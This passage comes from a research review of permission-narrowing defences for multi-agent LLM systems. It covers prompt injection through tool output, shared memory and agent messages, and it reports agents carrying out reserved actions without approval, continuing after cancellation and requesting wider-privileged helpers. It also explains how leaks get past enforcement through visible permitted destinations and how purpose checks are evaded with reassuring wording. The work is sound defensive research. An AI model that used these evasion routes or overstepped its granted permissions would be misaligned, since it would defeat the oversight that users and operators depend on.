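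The tests cover five kinds of office work, each with one permitted destination:

| Task | Confidential data | Permitted destination |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting email | private email thread | reply to the user |
| Scheduling | list of attendees | internal calendar |
| Summarising a contract | confidential clauses | reply to the user |
| Reviewing code | undisclosed security flaw | comment in the code repository |
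| Following up with a customer | customer record | internal note |

The planted text arrives through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. It contains an instruction to send data outside, to create a helper with wider permissions, or to keep working after somebody has cancelled the task. Five tasks, three routes and three goals make 45 attacks. Each attack has a benign counterpart in which the agent must send data to the permitted destination, so software that blocked everything would fail the benign cases.

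Two small open models were tested on 45 cases. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of them, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. The enforcement point blocked every proposal. As Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge, any software that implemented their rules correctly would do the same, because each attack plainly breaks one of them. How readily the models followed planted text is more informative, though both date from 2024 and newer models may resist it better.

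The researchers also ran Qwen in 90 longer exercises, half of them with attacks. The agents exchanged messages and could revise their plan once after a refusal. Without enforcement, data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs. With enforcement, it leaked in 9 of 45, and the agents completed all 45 benign tasks. In one run, after a refusal, the agent tried again to send the same data to the same outside address.

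All nine remaining leaks occurred in code review, which had nine attacked runs. The enforcement point therefore stopped every leak in the other four tasks but none in code review.

### Leaks through a permitted destination

In the code review task, the agent has permission to post comments that outsiders can read, so an attacker who controls the agent can reveal the undisclosed flaw in a comment.

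In Proposition 1, Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that an enforcement point cannot prevent such a leak if it bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants but ignores a message's content and length. An agent can then leak secrets through any permitted destination that an outsider can see.

Suppose the forensics agent may post its findings in a ticket that an outside contractor can read. It could post either of these:

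- "Host 10.0.5.42 contacted a known malicious domain."
- A list of every domain the host looked up that day.

Both messages come from the same agent, have the same stated purpose, carry the "DNS logs" label and go to the same ticket. The proof is essentially that the enforcement point therefore can't distinguish them, so if it allows the first, it must allow the second.

The proof assumes that the secret carries the same labels as the permitted message. If trusted software gave the finance director's lookups a separate label, the enforcement point could keep them out of the ticket. DelegateGuard's design includes such labels, but some of the tests let the agents declare the labels themselves, so a hijacked agent could leave one out. Even perfect labels wouldn't distinguish a short finding from the full list if both came from the same records.

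The researchers confirmed that visibility was the cause by adding three more tasks with visible destinations. Of 84 attacks, 36 leaked data. When they treated every permitted destination as internal, none did.

Checking the content of messages would close this gap, but the simple check the researchers tried also blocked legitimate messages. It stopped any message containing the secret text, which prevented every leak but blocked four of the five legitimate messages, because the agents' job was to send confidential data to the right person. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend combining their enforcement point with a content check and explicit approval for releasing confidential data to visible destinations. In the breach investigation, it may be easier to keep the contractor out of the ticket.

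### How much narrowing contributed to DelegateGuard

A fixed list of permitted destinations for each task stopped as many leaks as DelegateGuard. Of 26 harder attacks, 18 leaked data when nothing restricted the agents. Three leaked with the list and three with DelegateGuard, all in code review. In a larger test with scripted agents, each reduced the leak rate from 0.73 to 0.20.

Some of the 26 attacks involved creating a helper with wider permissions. DelegateGuard refuses to create the helper. The fixed list allows it but still stopped the helper from sending data to an unlisted address, so DelegateGuard's refusal didn't prevent any additional leaks in this test.

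In ten other cases, DelegateGuard blocked an action that the list allowed. In five of them, an agent tried to continue after somebody had cancelled the task. In the other five, an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. Blocking the first five depended on cascading revocation, so only the wrong-data cases could reflect the value of narrower grants.

Much of the protection in the main tests also came from the root grant. It excluded the outside address from the start, so even an agent that passed on its whole grant could not have given access to that address. When the researchers added the address to the root grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard stopped only the 15 that relied on cancelled tasks.

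These tests therefore support a tight root grant and checks outside the model more than further narrowing at each step. In the breach investigation, however, the root grant covers every host, so most of the protection against a hijacked log reader has to come from the later grants. DelegateGuard's tests don't measure that protection, and its grants have no fields for a host, a period or an expiry time.

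In DelegateGuard, trusted software turns the user's task into the root grant. In these tests, the software used templates the researchers had written. A company would have to write its own templates and keep them from becoming too broad.

### SentinelAgent

In SentinelAgent, agents send every delegation to a central service, much as in token exchange. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent* (not the Patil who studied pooled information), designed it for US government agencies. The service contains ordinary software instead of a chatbot that could follow planted instructions, although it uses a small language model for one check. It enforces seven properties:

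1. No agent passes on more permissions than it has.
2. Each subtask fits the purpose of the original request.
3. The original policy restrictions apply at every step.
4. An auditor can trace any action back to the person who authorised it.
5. After the service detects a violation, it limits how much more harm can follow.
6. Agents make only the calls their grants permit.
7. Agents return only permitted types of output.

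In one example, an agent that handles benefit claims asks a second agent to read a citizen's records. The second agent tries to send the records outside, but the service blocks the call because it isn't on the agent's list of permitted calls. The second agent then makes a permitted call to read the records but produces a demographic profile. The service blocks the profile too, because the grant permits only record data, summaries and counts.

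Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate work. The table shows how many attacks each combination of checks stopped. No combination raised a false alarm.

| Checks switched on | Attacks stopped, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the subtask, using an off-the-shelf model | 20 |
| Permitted calls | 130 |
| Permitted outputs | 20 |
| Permitted calls and outputs | 150 |
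| All three | 150 |

The purpose check therefore added nothing to the final score, though it can stop an attack before the agent receives a grant. Patil also gives a score of 88.3% for a version trained on government examples. That figure seems to come from a separate test during training, since 88.3% of 150 attacks isn't a whole number.

The table has no row for narrowing alone. Narrowing contributes indirectly, because the service derives each agent's list of permitted calls from its narrowed grant. In 30 of the attacks, for instance, an agent with permission for one kind of work tried calls that belonged to another. Patil could have measured how many of the 130 attacks depended on narrowing by giving every agent the root grant and leaving the check on calls switched on, but reports no such test. The paper does include one constructed attack that succeeds only if narrowing is switched off,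 which shows that the rule isn't redundant but not how often it matters.

### Checking an agent's stated purpose

SentinelAgent checks purpose by comparing each subtask's description with the user's original request. It first looks for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the subtask contradicts the request. If the model finds a contradiction, the software still allows the subtask when its description contains a reassuring word such as "verify" and no suspicious words.

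When Patil tested this check alone against 23 carefully worded attacks, it caught only 3 (13%). The rule about reassuring words probably doesn't help, since attackers can write "verify" too. A hijacked forensics agent could try to get the finance director's DNS logs by asking to "verify that no other machine shows the same pattern".

Better software wouldn't fully solve this, because the same words can describe honest and dishonest work. One of Patil's examples is "Generate statistical summary of claim denial patterns", which could help an agency find unfair decisions or deny more claims.

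According to Patil, the checks on calls and outputs still caught the attacks that the purpose check missed. But the output check tests only the type of a result. If the log reader falsely reported that it had found nothing suspicious, its report would still be of a permitted type. DelegateGuard has a similar limitation, since it doesn't check the content of permitted messages.

### What the model checking establishes

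Patil also checked SentinelAgent's design with TLA+, a language for describing how a system can move from one state to another. Here a state would record which grants exist, what each allows and which the service has revoked. A program called TLC followed every possible sequence of steps in a small model of the system and checked six of the seven properties in each state. It reached 2,744,789 states and found no violations.

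This establishes that, within the model, no sequence of delegations, calls and revocations breaks those six properties. Ordinary tests can't establish that, because they cover only the sequences somebody thought to try. But the result has several limits:

- It covers a finite model, so a larger system could in principle behave differently. The number of states measures the size of the search, not the probability that the system is safe.
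- It covers the design and not the code, which is about 350 lines long. If the code compared two grants incorrectly, an agent could still receive too much.
- It assumes that the central service is honest. Patil acknowledges that all the guarantees fail if an attacker takes the service over.
- It excludes the check on purpose, whose results are only probable.

SentinelAgent also represents a grant as a set of permitted actions. TLC therefore couldn't have determined whether "siem:network-flows" includes "siem:dns-logs", which was the problem in the published chain.

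### How far to trust the results

The designers of both systems wrote their own tests. Patil acknowledges that the attack categories were designed so that at least one of three checks would catch each of them, so a score of 100% is weak evidence about attacks that someone else might devise. Patil calculates with 95% confidence that the true detection rate is between 97.5% and 100%, but that calculation treats the 150 attacks as a random sample of real ones, which they aren't.

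Patil also describes an "independent red team", whose 45 attacks all failed. The attacks used different methods, such as altered web addresses, but Patil doesn't identify any outside testers and says a benchmark built by external adversaries would be stronger evidence. Muruaga did better in this respect by testing *Bounded Agents* on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which other researchers built.

Neither experiment took place in a working security team. DelegateGuard processed 517,401 real emails from the energy company Enron, but because it never reads the text, the test mainly showed that it could handle the volume. SentinelAgent's live tests used GPT-4o mini in 20 invented government scenarios. In a real investigation, people would write the root grants under pressure, and the agents would need access that nobody had planned for.

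### What narrowing costs when nobody attacks

Nobody seems to have replicated either experiment independently. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests its own narrowing rule on 600 ordinary office tasks with no attackers. Each user reserved some actions for later approval, so an agent might have to draft a medical referral without faxing it.

Without any defence, groups of agents under a supervisor carried out a reserved action in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.4% for a single agent. The groups' rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The lead agent usually omitted the restriction when it restated the task at the first handoff.

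The researchers compared two defences. Both start with a policy that software derives from the user's request. One checks every action against that original policy, while the other lets each agent narrow the policy before passing it on.

| | Original policy throughout | Policy narrowed at each handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions carried out | fewer | none |
| Necessary calls blocked, at most | 3.5% | 54.5% |
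| Change in task completion, at most | 4.5 percentage points | 36.3 percentage points |

Narrowing was safer but often stopped the agents from doing their jobs. They couldn't foresee what later agents would need, so they removed permissions that the task required. The software approved every request for confirmation automatically. A person who refused some requests might have prevented more of the reserved actions.

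Keeping the original policy means using a tight root grant and never narrowing it. That worked well here because the software wrote a separate policy for each task and nobody hijacked an agent. In the breach investigation, the same approach would let a hijacked log reader search everything the coordinator can. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the downside of narrowing but not its main benefit.

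They also found that testing each model separately can be misleading. Without a defence, groups led by GPT-5.6 Sol carried out reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks when the other agents also ran on Sol, but in 24.9% when those agents ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. Both figures are averages over the arrangements with supervisors. A company might well choose a cheap model for the log reader, since searching logs is a simple job.

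### Do models choose suitable grants?

Models also grant too much access. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as managers in 41 workplace scenarios. Each manager had to create other agents and choose their tools and files. Its file score was the share of the files available to each agent that the agent opened. The best manager, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2%, so its agents typically received about twice as many files as they used. The worst, GLM-4.7 Flash, scored 11.7%. Most managers did better at choosing tools, scoring around 70–80%.

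The extra access didn't help the managers complete more tasks. But the score is only a rough measure of overgranting, because an agent may open a file it doesn't need, and a careful manager may include a file that turns out to be irrelevant. The score also doesn't penalise a manager for leaving out something necessary.

These findings don't contradict those of Xu and colleagues. Predicting what another agent will need is difficult, and a model can grant too few permissions or too many. *From Procedures to Permissions* describes another benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out necessary permissions while granting unnecessary ones.

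Granting too little is probably the worse mistake for the log reader. A second day of DNS logs would add only 24 host-source-hours to what a hijacked log reader could read, while a missing day could hide the intruder's server. Granting too much is riskier for the coordinator, because a careless grant could cover all 2,000 hosts.

Training can improve these choices. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used written instructions for common jobs, which indicate the tools and files each step requires, to produce 2,871 training examples. On the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, training on these examples raised the file score of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 35.4% to 59.5% and its task completion from 45.0% to 56.6%, so tighter grants need not make agents less useful. Many security teams already have written procedures for investigating breaches, and these could perhaps be used to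 produce training examples too.

Giving models more information about their tools may help without training. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated its 544 scenarios with eight models and labelled each tool with its privilege level. The labels reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. But on most models, they mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the weaker ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. These experiments tested how agents choose among their own tools, so the effect on delegation is uncertain.

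Tokens can't solve this problem. *CAPMAS* (2026), another design based on macaroons, points out that a macaroon can't determine which permissions a request warrants. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that an agent may need an external verifier to approve what it passes on. A verifier could easily flag a grant that gave the log reader access to all 2,000 hosts, but it would have to examine the evidence to judge whether 9 April was the right day.
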